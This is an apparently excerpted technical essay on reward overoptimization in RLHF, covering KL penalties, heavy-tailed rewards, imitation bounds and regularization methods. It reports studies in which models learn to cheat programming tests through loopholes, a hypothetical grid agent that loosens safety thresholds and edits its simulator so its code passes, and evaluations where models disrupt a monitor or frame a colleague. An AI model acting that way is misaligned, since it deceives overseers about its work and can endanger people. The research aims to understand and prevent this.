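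Excessive length is a common early fault. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a response predicted its log-ratio ln(π/π0) better in small models than in large ones, and better under small KL budgets than under large ones. They suggest that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features that distinguish preferred answers. A small budget can therefore keep the text readable while concentrating the policy's change on a crude feature. Other readable faults depend on the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies.

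Gao and colleagues give a series of best-of-n answers to a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 1 the answer is a ramble about mussels, and at n = 10 it is "A sponge", which is correct. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 the highest-scoring answer is first a tornado and then a bore hole, and at n = 30,000 it is a pothole. The proxy reward rises from −0.19 to 0.95 across the series. Every answer after the first is a clear statement, and a reader who didn't know the riddle might accept several of them. The gold model is also wrong here, since it scores the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48. This is one question with a small proxy, and gold scores for single questions vary much more than the averages.

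PPO can move the policy much further from the reference model, far enough that the damage becomes visible. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports two one-billion-parameter summarizers that ended about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model, despite a KL penalty with β = 0.05. GPT preferred their summaries to human ones less than 20% of the time. The paper's sample runs its words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", but a patient reader can still follow it, and it reads like a summary of a real post. Both runs succeeded by the training objective, because the proxy reward rose by more than the penalty.

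Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers for Reddit posts against an early reward model, using a range of β values, and asked people to compare the results with human summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until people liked them less as their predicted quality rose. The paper includes samples from a policy about 250 nats from the reference model. Summaries had at most 48 tokens, so this is at least 5 nats per token, about half the divergence of random tokens.

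Even these samples are partly intelligible, and Stiennon's group note that they still give the rough gist of the post. One begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", and the human summary of the same post does describe a landlord who hasn't repaired a fridge. The samples all follow one template, in which somebody stubbornly does something, this is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the writer begs for help, with the same misspellings each time.

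The "pls halp" that ends several of the printed samples may have started as a much milder fault. Another reward model of the same size usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. It scored the unaltered human summary higher only 34% of the time. An unnecessary question like this is easy to overlook, but strong optimization of a similar preference could well have produced "pls halp". If so, the same reward error causes the fluent fault near the reference model and the grotesque one farther from it.

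These samples come from different models and rewards, so they are not stages of a single run. Other results don't fit a steady decline from fluent to meaningless text. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) trained a policy to continue film reviews positively. Looser KL limits raised the sentiment score and made the text less fluent, but with no limit the policy wrote stock phrases such as "worth watching" whatever the context. Ziegler's group had used a similar reward without a penalty and got nonsense. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found several faults in one kind of PPO training. One output was a meaningless mixture of technical and aerospace terms. Another was a long, readable answer about Caribbean travel that left out the price comparison the user had asked for.

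The order can even reverse. In Verma's account of common faults, degenerate repetition appears between steps 50 and 150, when the reward favours surface features such as length or keywords and the KL penalty is weak. Correct but needlessly long answers typically appear later, between steps 100 and 200. Verma traces the growing length to how the loss averages over tokens, so the order of the faults can depend on the training code as well as the reward.

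## When can a small departure from the reference model still do great harm?

KL penalties, KL budgets and early stopping all keep the policy near the reference model π0, on the assumption that a policy close to π0 behaves much like it. That assumption can fail if a few rare outputs earn enormous rewards, if π0 only imitates the people developers trust, or if slight changes to many actions add up.

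### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

An output that the policy produces one time in a thousand contributes a thousandth of its log-ratio ln(π/π0) to the KL divergence and a thousandth of its reward to the average reward. But a reward can be far larger than a log-ratio, and Kwa and colleagues based a proof on this difference.

Suppose that under the reference model the chance of a proxy reward above s is 1/s², for every s of at least 1. The average reward is then 2. One response in a million scores above 1,000, and such responses average 2,000. Now let the policy produce them one time in a thousand and otherwise copy the reference model. The average reward rises by about 0.001 × 2,000, or 2, and the divergence is

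0.001 ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.006 nats

Even at β = 100, the penalty would be only 0.6. If the rewards had followed a normal distribution, a departure of 0.006 nats could have raised the average reward by at most 0.11 standard deviations.

Rarer, higher-scoring responses add even more reward per nat of KL divergence from the reference model. One in a trillion of the reference model's responses scores above a million. Producing such responses one time in ten thousand raises the average reward by about 200 and adds less than 0.002 nats of divergence.

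Kwa's group prove that this works for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, in that some other distribution has an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small divergence from the original. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding s shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−as) with a > 0. When the reward is heavy-tailed, the sum Z in the formula for π* is infinite, so J has no maximum at any β. The result applies to language models because generation only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. A model can therefore produce any distribution over whole responses by adjusting its token probabilities.

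If the true reward has light tails, such a small divergence barely changes its average. The policy then earns a huge proxy reward but is no better than the reference model, which Kwa's group call catastrophic Goodhart. By itself, this wastes training but does no harm. Great harm also requires the rare outputs to be very bad. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same theorems, notes that if the true reward is heavy-tailed too, its average could even fall without limit. In the first example, a service that answers a million prompts a day would give about one extreme response a day under the reference model and a thousand under the policy.

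The reward models that Kwa's group tested showed little sign of heavy tails. The group searched for a high-scoring token string and also scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Scores from a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters were roughly normally distributed, while the results for Starling were less clear. A model with a limit on response length has finitely many possible responses, so there is a highest score. The theorem matters in practice only if scores become large enough before responses reach that length limit.

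The forum post argues that heavy tails are more likely when rewards come from real-world outcomes. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and simulated robots have exploited faulty physics to reach values thousands of times higher than normal. If raters use an open-ended scale, a policy might also persuade one of them to enter an enormous number.

One reader replied that the policy would have to sample these outputs during training, where their outlying scores should make them easy to catch. The author called the criticism fair, but worried about future training methods whose workings people could not observe. Kwa's group think ordinary training would more likely increase reward and divergence together, and they don't predict that it would find such a policy.

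### Limits on the probability ratio

Bounding the reward removes the problem but has a drawback. Kwa's group give the example of a trading agent that learns from its profits. If developers bound its reward, the agent has no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one.

Another remedy replaces the KL divergence with a measure that grows faster when the policy makes a rare output much more common. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order q, for q above 1:

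D_q(π‖π0) = [1/(q − 1)] ln Σ π0(y) [π(y)/π0(y)]^q

The Rényi divergence of order q approaches the KL divergence as q approaches 1. At q = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π/π0 − 1 over the policy's outputs. The policy that gained 2 points at a KL divergence of 0.006 nats has a Rényi divergence of 0.69 nats at q = 2. The one that gained 200 points at a KL divergence of less than 0.002 nats has a Rényi divergence of 9.2 nats.

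Under a cap on D_q, the best policy has the form

π(y) ∝ π0(y) [max(r(y) − c, 0)]^(1/(q−1))

where c is a threshold that depends on the cap. At q = 2, a response's probability grows in proportion to its reward above the threshold, whereas a KL penalty makes it grow exponentially.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the chance of the proxy reward exceeding s falls at least as fast as e^(−(s/k)^θ) for some positive k and θ, a cap on D_q limits the gain in proxy reward. Their result covers many heavy tails but not the 1/s² tail in the example. For that tail, Hölder's inequality still gives a finite limit if q is above 2. Best-of-n sampling is also fairly safe, because it caps the probability ratio at n.

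Common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so Zhang and colleagues had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially to test the method. The proxy and gold scores then agreed better under higher-order penalties than under a KL penalty.

### Light tails don't guarantee safety

Kwa's group also prove that if the true reward and the reward error are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's expected true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

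In the formula for π*, substituting r = t + ε splits the factor exp(r/β) into exp(t/β) × exp(ε/β). If t and ε are independent, the second factor doesn't affect how t is distributed, so the policy's true quality improves exactly as much as it would if the reward had no error.

In practice, a reward model's errors are probably not independent of quality. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, true reward fell under strong optimization, even though reward models of this kind seem to have light tails. Kwa's group think it fell because the errors depended on quality.

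They also give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, yet optimization soon stops helping. The true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error has a variance of 4 where the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero elsewhere. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with lucky errors, so the average true reward never rises far, however strict the selection. (The paper gives its limit as 0. It is actually 1, because within the mediocre range the better outputs need less luck.)

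Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens without independence in two cases. In one, the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. Among outputs with a proxy reward above a high threshold m, the average true reward is then about

m (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the variance of the true reward, a, is larger than the variance of the error, b. This guarantees that a + c is positive, where c is the covariance of the true reward and the error, so the true reward rises with the proxy reward. Without that assumption, the true reward can fall, even if both it and the error have light tails. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward lowers the true reward by a quarter of a point.

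In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the true reward is smallest. Selecting for a high proxy reward then drives the true reward to its minimum. The true reward falls faster when the error's tail is *lighter*, because a large error is then stronger evidence of a bad output. To decide whether optimization is safe, developers would therefore need to know what the high-error outputs are like, as well as how heavy the reward model's tails are.

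### Imitating trusted people

The reference model learned to predict people's writing. Developers may trust those people at least not to do certain terrible things, but the model is only a statistical imitation of them. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether a policy that stays close to the imitation also stays close to the people.

A policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference model and a large one from the trusted people, even when the people's divergence from the reference model is small. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. With ordinary distances, if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action and the reference model takes it 1% of the time. The people's divergence from the reference model is −ln 0.99,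 or about 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the reference model exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

Pretraining keeps the divergence of human writing from the model's distribution small. Measured in this direction, the divergence rises sharply if the model rules out something people do write, but only slightly if it leaves a small probability for things they would never write.

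Cohen and colleagues then consider an idealized imitator that applies Bayes' rule perfectly to every program that could have generated the people's behaviour. It gives a program of L bits a prior weight of 2^−L, so simpler explanations count for more. This method, Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed, but it is a standard ideal of careful prediction.

For any program that fits the behaviour so far of the people being imitated, a longer program could behave identically until some event happens for the first time, and pursue maximum reward from then on. Past data can't separate the two programs, because they have made the same predictions. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the longer program has at least 2^−Δ of the shorter one's weight. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least 2^−Δ to a switch to reward-seeking.

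A policy that makes this switch incurs a divergence of at most Δ ln 2 nats. Most of that cost comes at the start, since the imitator soon learns to expect more of the same. The length of the addition is

Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vp)

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the policy's objective, E is the new event, v is any value below the best achievable one, and p is the probability that the imitator gives to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through plans. Cohen's Theorem 1 states that some policy achieves more than v while keeping its divergence below a bound proportional to Δ. (The paper divides Δ by log 2 where the argument here multiplies, which only makes the bound looser.)

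The bound doesn't depend on how much human data the imitator has seen or on how long the policy acts afterwards. More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

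The risk depends on whether developers limit the policy's average divergence per action or its lifetime total. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the switch could require up to 693 nats of divergence over the policy's lifetime, far more than the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a short story continuation. A sufficiently tight limit on the lifetime total would therefore prevent the switch. A limit on the average would not, because 693 nats spread over a million actions is less than 0.0007 nats per action.

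The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it or that a neural network predicts in the way the ideal imitator does. The policy's danger also depends on a separate assumption, that getting nearly maximal reward requires doing something terrible, such as taking control of the reward from people.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether a real language model has the same weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. The open model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and was also the reference model. After each student reply, a classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Episodes lasted 256 tokens.

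The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty but could not find a value of β that worked. When the policy found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. They switched to a KL budget for the whole episode, set at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others, and built the policy so that it could not exceed it.

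With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated each empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it used nearly all its budget on the same strategy, with moderate success.

Most of the divergence came in the first few exchanges. After several silences, the reference model itself predicts more silence, much as it would continue a run of random numbers, so the policy can stay silent with little further divergence. Longer episodes allowed less divergence per token under the same total budget, yet the teacher with a 10-nat budget was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the teacher with a 20-nat budget was silent more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure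 total divergence rather than divergence per token.

Cohen's group had GPT-3.5 compare transcripts, and it rated the untrained model better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. Anyone reading the transcript would notice a silent teacher, whose behaviour is neither gibberish nor capable pursuit of the wrong goal. Cohen's group call the result bad but not catastrophic. It supports the claim that a small budget can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. The theorem also assumes that nearly maximal reward generally comes from simple behaviour, which the experiment doesn't test.

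### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL limit but replace the reference model with a pessimistic imitator. This imitator keeps the most plausible explanations of the people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose it keeps two explanations. One gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator gives A 0.6 and B 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a person for help.

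With suitable settings, the true explanation stays in the set with high probability. When it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a policy that stays within a KL budget measured from the imitator also stays within that budget measured from the people. The imitator gives probability zero to anything the people would never do, so no policy with a finite budget can do it.

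The main drawback is the need for help. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare but need not stop. If the probability of asking fell as 1/√t, the sum of cubes would be finite, but people would still face about 2,000 requests in the first million steps, and the requests would continue forever.

Nobody has a practical way to build this imitator. Cohen's group suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a step towards it, but they hesitate to rely on such a collection where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same explanation. A policy that avoids everything people might not do could also miss useful strategies that no person has thought of.

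### Small changes that add up

In a long task, each action affects the situations that follow. A policy can therefore act almost like the reference model at every step and still end up in a very different situation.

Small departures can add up over many steps, as they do in a random walk. The reference model steps left or right with equal probability, and the policy steps right 52% of the time. The divergence is only 0.0008 nats per step, but after 10,000 steps the policy is on average 400 places to the right, four standard deviations from the reference model's average position. The total divergence is then 8 nats, but a penalty on the average per step is still very small.

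*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward was the patient's health, while the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference model at any given glucose level, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

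Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing occupancy measures, which cover the states that a policy reaches as well as its actions. They assume that under the reference model's occupancy measure the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ. They then prove that

G ≥ (1/ρ) [P − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

where G and P are the policy's gains in true and proxy reward over the reference model, each in standard deviations, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures.

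The bound follows from splitting the standardized proxy into ρ times the standardized true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. In the worst case, the whole change goes into increasing the remainder, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that gain to √χ². With ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. With a proxy gain of 0.5, the bound is negative, so it does not guarantee any improvement.

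This result holds even if the error depends on the true reward. But developers need to know ρ, at least roughly, and the policy must avoid states that the reference model never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities cannot give a comparable guarantee.

Computing occupancy measures exactly is impractical in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference model's, and use its output to estimate the divergence. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher (less negative) values are better, and traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

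| Task | Reference model | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

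Training without a penalty was disastrous in every task. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the policy made its cars block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic flowing freely. A KL penalty on actions prevented the disasters but did not improve results in the glucose-control task, where penalties on occupancy recovered most of the possible gain. In that task, whether the penalty compared actions or occupancy mattered far more than whether it used KL or chi-squared. In the tomato game, using chi-squared instead of KL made the larger difference. No method came close to the possible gain in the pandemic task.

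The table shows each method at the penalty coefficient that gave the highest true reward. Developers without access to the true reward could not choose the coefficient this way, although Laidlaw and colleagues found that the occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of coefficients.

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the action is the whole response, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same. Chi-squared and KL penalties still differ in this setting, where chi-squared had a slightly higher gold score, 16.94 compared with 16.81. The reference model scored 16.37, and a policy without a penalty scored 9.16. The distinction between actions and states matters more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Kwa's group add that a KL penalty on occupancy would still be weak against heavy-tailed errors, so moving the penalty from actions to occupancy solves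 only part of the problem.

### Training where the reward is accurate

All these penalties use distance from some reference as a stand-in for the accuracy of the reward. Some recent methods are designed to target that accuracy more directly.

Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that if two similar answers get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong. A policy that sits on a sharp peak of the proxy reward, where small changes cost a lot of reward, is therefore likely to be exploiting an error. Their method, gradient regularization, maximizes

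E[r(x, y)] − c ‖∇E[r(x, y)]‖²

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and c is a coefficient. The second term favours flat regions, where small changes to the model make little difference to its reward. Estimating it requires a second gradient calculation, which in one experiment lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the extra cost was small.

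On the school mathematics problems with a language model as judge, the larger policy reached 67.8% accuracy with gradient regularization and no KL penalty, about 12 points more than with the KL penalty. The smaller policy reached 41.0%, about 17 points more. In a test of general instructions, a policy with 3 billion parameters was preferred to reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. The model that judged this test had also supplied the preference labels, so the test couldn't reveal errors in that model's preferences.

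A related method keeps the KL penalty but regularly resets the reference model to the current policy. For the ideal policy, k rounds with penalty coefficient β are equivalent to one round with β/k. In practice, resets raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter summarizer from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no single β without resets did as well. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the long training between resets, which lets the policy settle into flatter regions.

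Their theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, neither of which quite fits text. They also warn that the method could favour a region where the proxy reward is flat but wrong, though they didn't observe this. Flattering answers may lie in such a region. If a reward model gives every agreeable answer about the same bonus, small changes in wording hardly affect the reward, and the gradient gives no sign that the bonus is an error.

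Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead look for text unlike the reward model's training data. They train the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in that data. A token counts as unsupported if the model predicts that it never follows the preceding text.

Dai and colleagues compared the reward model's preferences between pairs of responses with those of a larger gold model. The two models agreed 75.91% of the time for responses with only supported tokens, but 58.10% of the time, not much better than chance, for responses with any unsupported tokens.

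During training, the method gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. In the ideal case, the policy provably keeps improving until it earns the highest proxy reward possible with only supported tokens. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter policy and three sizes of reward model, the gold score kept rising along with the proxy reward, while most of the alternatives overoptimized. A KL penalty failed at smaller divergences than this policy reached safely, which suggests that a limit on KL divergence doesn't match the region where the reward is accurate.

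The method depends on the reward model being reliable on familiar text, but even on that text the reward model disagreed with the gold model in about a quarter of comparisons. As in Gao's setup, comparison with the gold model can't reveal errors that the raters themselves make. A policy could also become much more sycophantic while using only supported tokens.

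## Where does the competence in competent misbehaviour come from?

Most of the skill in competent misbehaviour comes from the reference model, which learned it from people's writing and code. A coding agent that gets a broken program past its tests, for example, has to know how the tests work and how to get around them. The reward doesn't contain this knowledge, since it only scores the result. Competence here means actually achieving the wrong goal, which can take more than fluent writing. The GPT-2 model with the reversed reward was fluent, but all it did was write obscene continuations.

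### Skills the reference model already has

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models, two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on programming problems they solved less than 2% of the time. The tests had three loopholes: a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or add a configuration file that interfered with the testing. The prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, but any program that passed the tests earned 4 points, even if it used a loophole. All four models learned to cheat under most of the penalties tested (β from 0 to 0.02). In a wider sweep with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, the model learned faster when the penalty was lower.

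In another version, the prompt left out the loopholes, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 synthetic news articles, blog posts and research papers describing them. Both Olmo models still learned to cheat, but both GPT-OSS models learned to only when the prompt described the loopholes. Before the reinforcement learning, models trained on these documents mentioned the loopholes in 25–30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, but very rarely used them without encouragement. A policy that knows about an exploit therefore still has to try it before the reward can make it more common.

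If the reference model occasionally tries an exploit, the KL penalty only weakly discourages the policy from cheating every time. Suppose the reference model cheats in one attempt out of 100. A policy that always cheats, in the same ways, has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the reference model. At β = 0.02, this lowers the objective J by 0.09, compared with the 4 points for passing.

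Current models seem to have the necessary skill before anyone rewards them for using it. In a follow-up, Golechha, Black and Bloom gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini tasks with known exploits, without letting them reason in writing first. The models could almost always come up with an exploit but usually did not use one, which the researchers attribute to safety training. A flawed reward therefore only has to change how often a model uses a skill it already has.

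### Why random behaviour can be safer than skill

If competence is what makes misbehaviour harmful, an incompetent policy should be fairly safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) build a theory on this intuition in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent chooses a policy, the environment produces an outcome, and the true reward t and the proxy reward r depend only on that outcome. They call such rewards consequentialist, whereas deontological rewards score the actions themselves.

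Two kinds of ignorance serve as reference points for judging what counts as a catastrophe. An uninformed policy, such as a neural network with random parameters, contains no information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot controlled by such a network would fall over and not get up. An uninformed reward also contains no information about the environment or the true reward, but the agent that maximizes it knows the environment perfectly. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world until the images scored well, and the result might look nothing like today's world.

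Let V₀ be the best expected true reward that an uninformed policy can achieve. Let q be half a standard deviation above the average true reward when a capable agent maximizes the best uninformed reward. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v, which designers may set anywhere between q and V₀. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where V₀ is far above q. Their theory therefore assumes that random behaviour is safe, which the robot example makes plausible but doesn't prove.

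Their main theorem concerns a perfectly informed agent that maximizes the proxy reward. To keep its performance at or above v, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

I(t; r) ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here p measures how attainable outcomes are. In each possible environment, a fully informed agent could bring about a specific outcome with some maximum probability. Averaging that maximum over the environments gives one number for each outcome, and p is the largest of these numbers.

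A simplified case shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose each outcome is safe with a small probability, independently of the others, and the environment will allow only one in every L outcomes. The designers don't know which outcomes it will allow, but the agent does, and it takes the allowed outcome with the highest proxy reward. One can think of the outcomes as L groups, only one of which will be possible. The proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group, and information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the designers need L times as much information as they would for one group.

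With v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracket comes to 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, and a comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe. The designers might also need millions or billions of safe outcomes to fall back on.

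Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility keeps running the grid. If it acts at random, it may cause minor problems, but it would need skill even to write a change that the utility's programmers accept. Suppose that its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid now risks a catastrophic blackout. Both changes are ordinary programming work, which a model trained on people's code would do easily.

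Designers could forbid both changes once they had thought of them. Marklund and colleagues accept this, but argue that there are too many other ways to fail for anyone to list them in advance. Their argument depends heavily on the assumption that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of another. They also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups with equal rewards. They argue that the factor 1/p would hardly shrink in this version, but they assume that similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. That seems doubtful for the grid, because there are many ways to keep the lights on and a capable agent could nearly always find one. If these outcomes formed a single group, p would be close to 1, and the bound in the example would fall to about 2.3 bits. Designers can also start with a reward model built on a pretrained language model, which already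 contains a good deal of information about what people want.

The theorem describes an agent that maximizes the proxy while it acts, but developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues leave it to future work to establish when such a model is safe.

### Staying close to a capable model

Marklund and colleagues describe KL penalties and early stopping as ways to constrain an agent's capabilities, and say that both can be seen as limiting how much the agent learns about its environment. That description fits an agent that starts out ignorant, but a pretrained model already knows how sensors, test suites and power grids work, and a KL penalty for moving away from that model doesn't remove the knowledge.

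Their theorem about constrained agents, which they call Goldilocks' law, uses a different reference. Under this law, however few bits the designers can supply, some proxy reward within that limit and some strength of KL penalty will give a better result than V₀, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The penalty holds the agent close to an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. If all uninformed policies are equally good, this mixture is the uniform distribution over policies, and the penalty resembles an entropy bonus more than the KL penalty of RLHF.

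The difference reverses which behaviour the penalty favours. In the grid example, random actions are nearly harmless and skilled ones are dangerous. Suppose the agent acts by writing commands of 20 tokens, and the reference model loosens a safety threshold in one out of 100 situations where that would reduce outages. Always loosening it in those situations produces a divergence of 4.6 nats, while typing random tokens produces at least 216, by the earlier calculation. A KL penalty towards a capable model therefore discourages random actions far more than skilled, dangerous ones.

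Restraint also comes from the reference model, and the penalty helps to preserve it. But as with the falsehoods in the earlier example, an action's rarity under the reference model adds little to the divergence. If the reference model loosened a threshold only once in a billion such situations, always loosening it would add just 20.7 nats. The penalty is also a deontological term in Marklund's sense, because it scores the agent's actions by how likely the reference model was to take them. An agent that maximizes J is therefore not the pure maximizer of the main theorem, though it comes close to one as β falls.

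A stronger penalty doesn't necessarily stop a policy from using a skill it already has. Liu and colleagues found that penalized policies still exploited a judge that scored answers directly, and they got similar results at every KL weight they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

In another paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the same researchers use different reference points. The upper one is the baseline value, V_b, which is the expected true reward if nobody deploys an agent. The lower one is the orthogonal value, V_o, the expected true reward of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, it is the course of events with the shortest description as a probability distribution, independent of the true reward. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

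V ≤ η V_o + (1 − η) V_b

In the paper's example on a small grid of squares, a person has already moved the state of the world close to a favoured square and continues to improve that state. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an expected reward below 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. Another example is a Minecraft player who has spent a long time building a city. If a computer filled every cell of the map with a random block, it would destroy the city, but it would be very unlikely to create the buildings the player would hate most, such as houses shaped like giant spiders. Catastrophe in this sense means undoing what people have built up, and a malicious agent could do worse.

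This definition suits pretrained agents better because the baseline doesn't depend on what an untrained network would do. Designers can ask whether the reference model would do better or worse than no agent. The paper doesn't show when a capable agent will cause a catastrophe, so the case for expecting one still rests on the theorem about perfectly informed agents and its assumptions.

### Does learning to cheat change conduct elsewhere?

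So far, the wrong goal has come from the training task. A policy that learns to exploit one reward might also start to behave badly in situations that training never covered. The formula for π* can't describe this, because it gives the best policy for each prompt separately. The KL penalty doesn't directly limit it either, since the penalty is normally computed only on training prompts.

Misbehaviour can spread from some prompts to others because one network produces all the responses. Suppose that 99% of the reference model's programs resemble the work of a careful programmer, who cheats once in 1,000 attempts, and 1% resemble that of a careless one, who cheats half the time. If only cheating earns the reward, the careless style grows from 1% of the output to 83%. Whatever else the network associates with carelessness may then become more common too. If the prompt instead says that cheating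 is fine, and both programmers cheat half the time as a result, the careless style stays at 1%. Developers call this remedy inoculation prompting.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found little spread from reward hacking to broader misalignment. It tested a version of the reasoning model o3-mini that had learned reward hacking, and a GPT-4o model trained on examples of it. Both scored 0% on the main test of misaligned answers. But in the GPT-4o model, an internal feature that the researchers link to a toxic persona was more active than in a comparison model that had not learned to cheat.

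Later in 2025, Anthropic reported a much stronger effect. According to Golechha and colleagues, Anthropic's models learned to exploit loopholes that had existed in its production training, then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha's group tried to reproduce this with open models, using the same six kinds of test but a stricter judge. The original judges had marked some of the smaller models' gibberish, confusion and misreadings of questions as misaligned, so Golechha's group counted only clear signs of bad intent.

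The open models learned to cheat consistently but misbehaved inconsistently. The table shows the average over all six tests and the results of the two that contributed most to it. In one, an AI worker could disrupt a new monitoring system, and in the other, an AI trading assistant could frame a colleague. The rows with loopholes in the prompt are runs that the researchers picked for their worst examples.

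| Model | How it learned of the loopholes | β | Average | Disrupts monitor | Frames colleague |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
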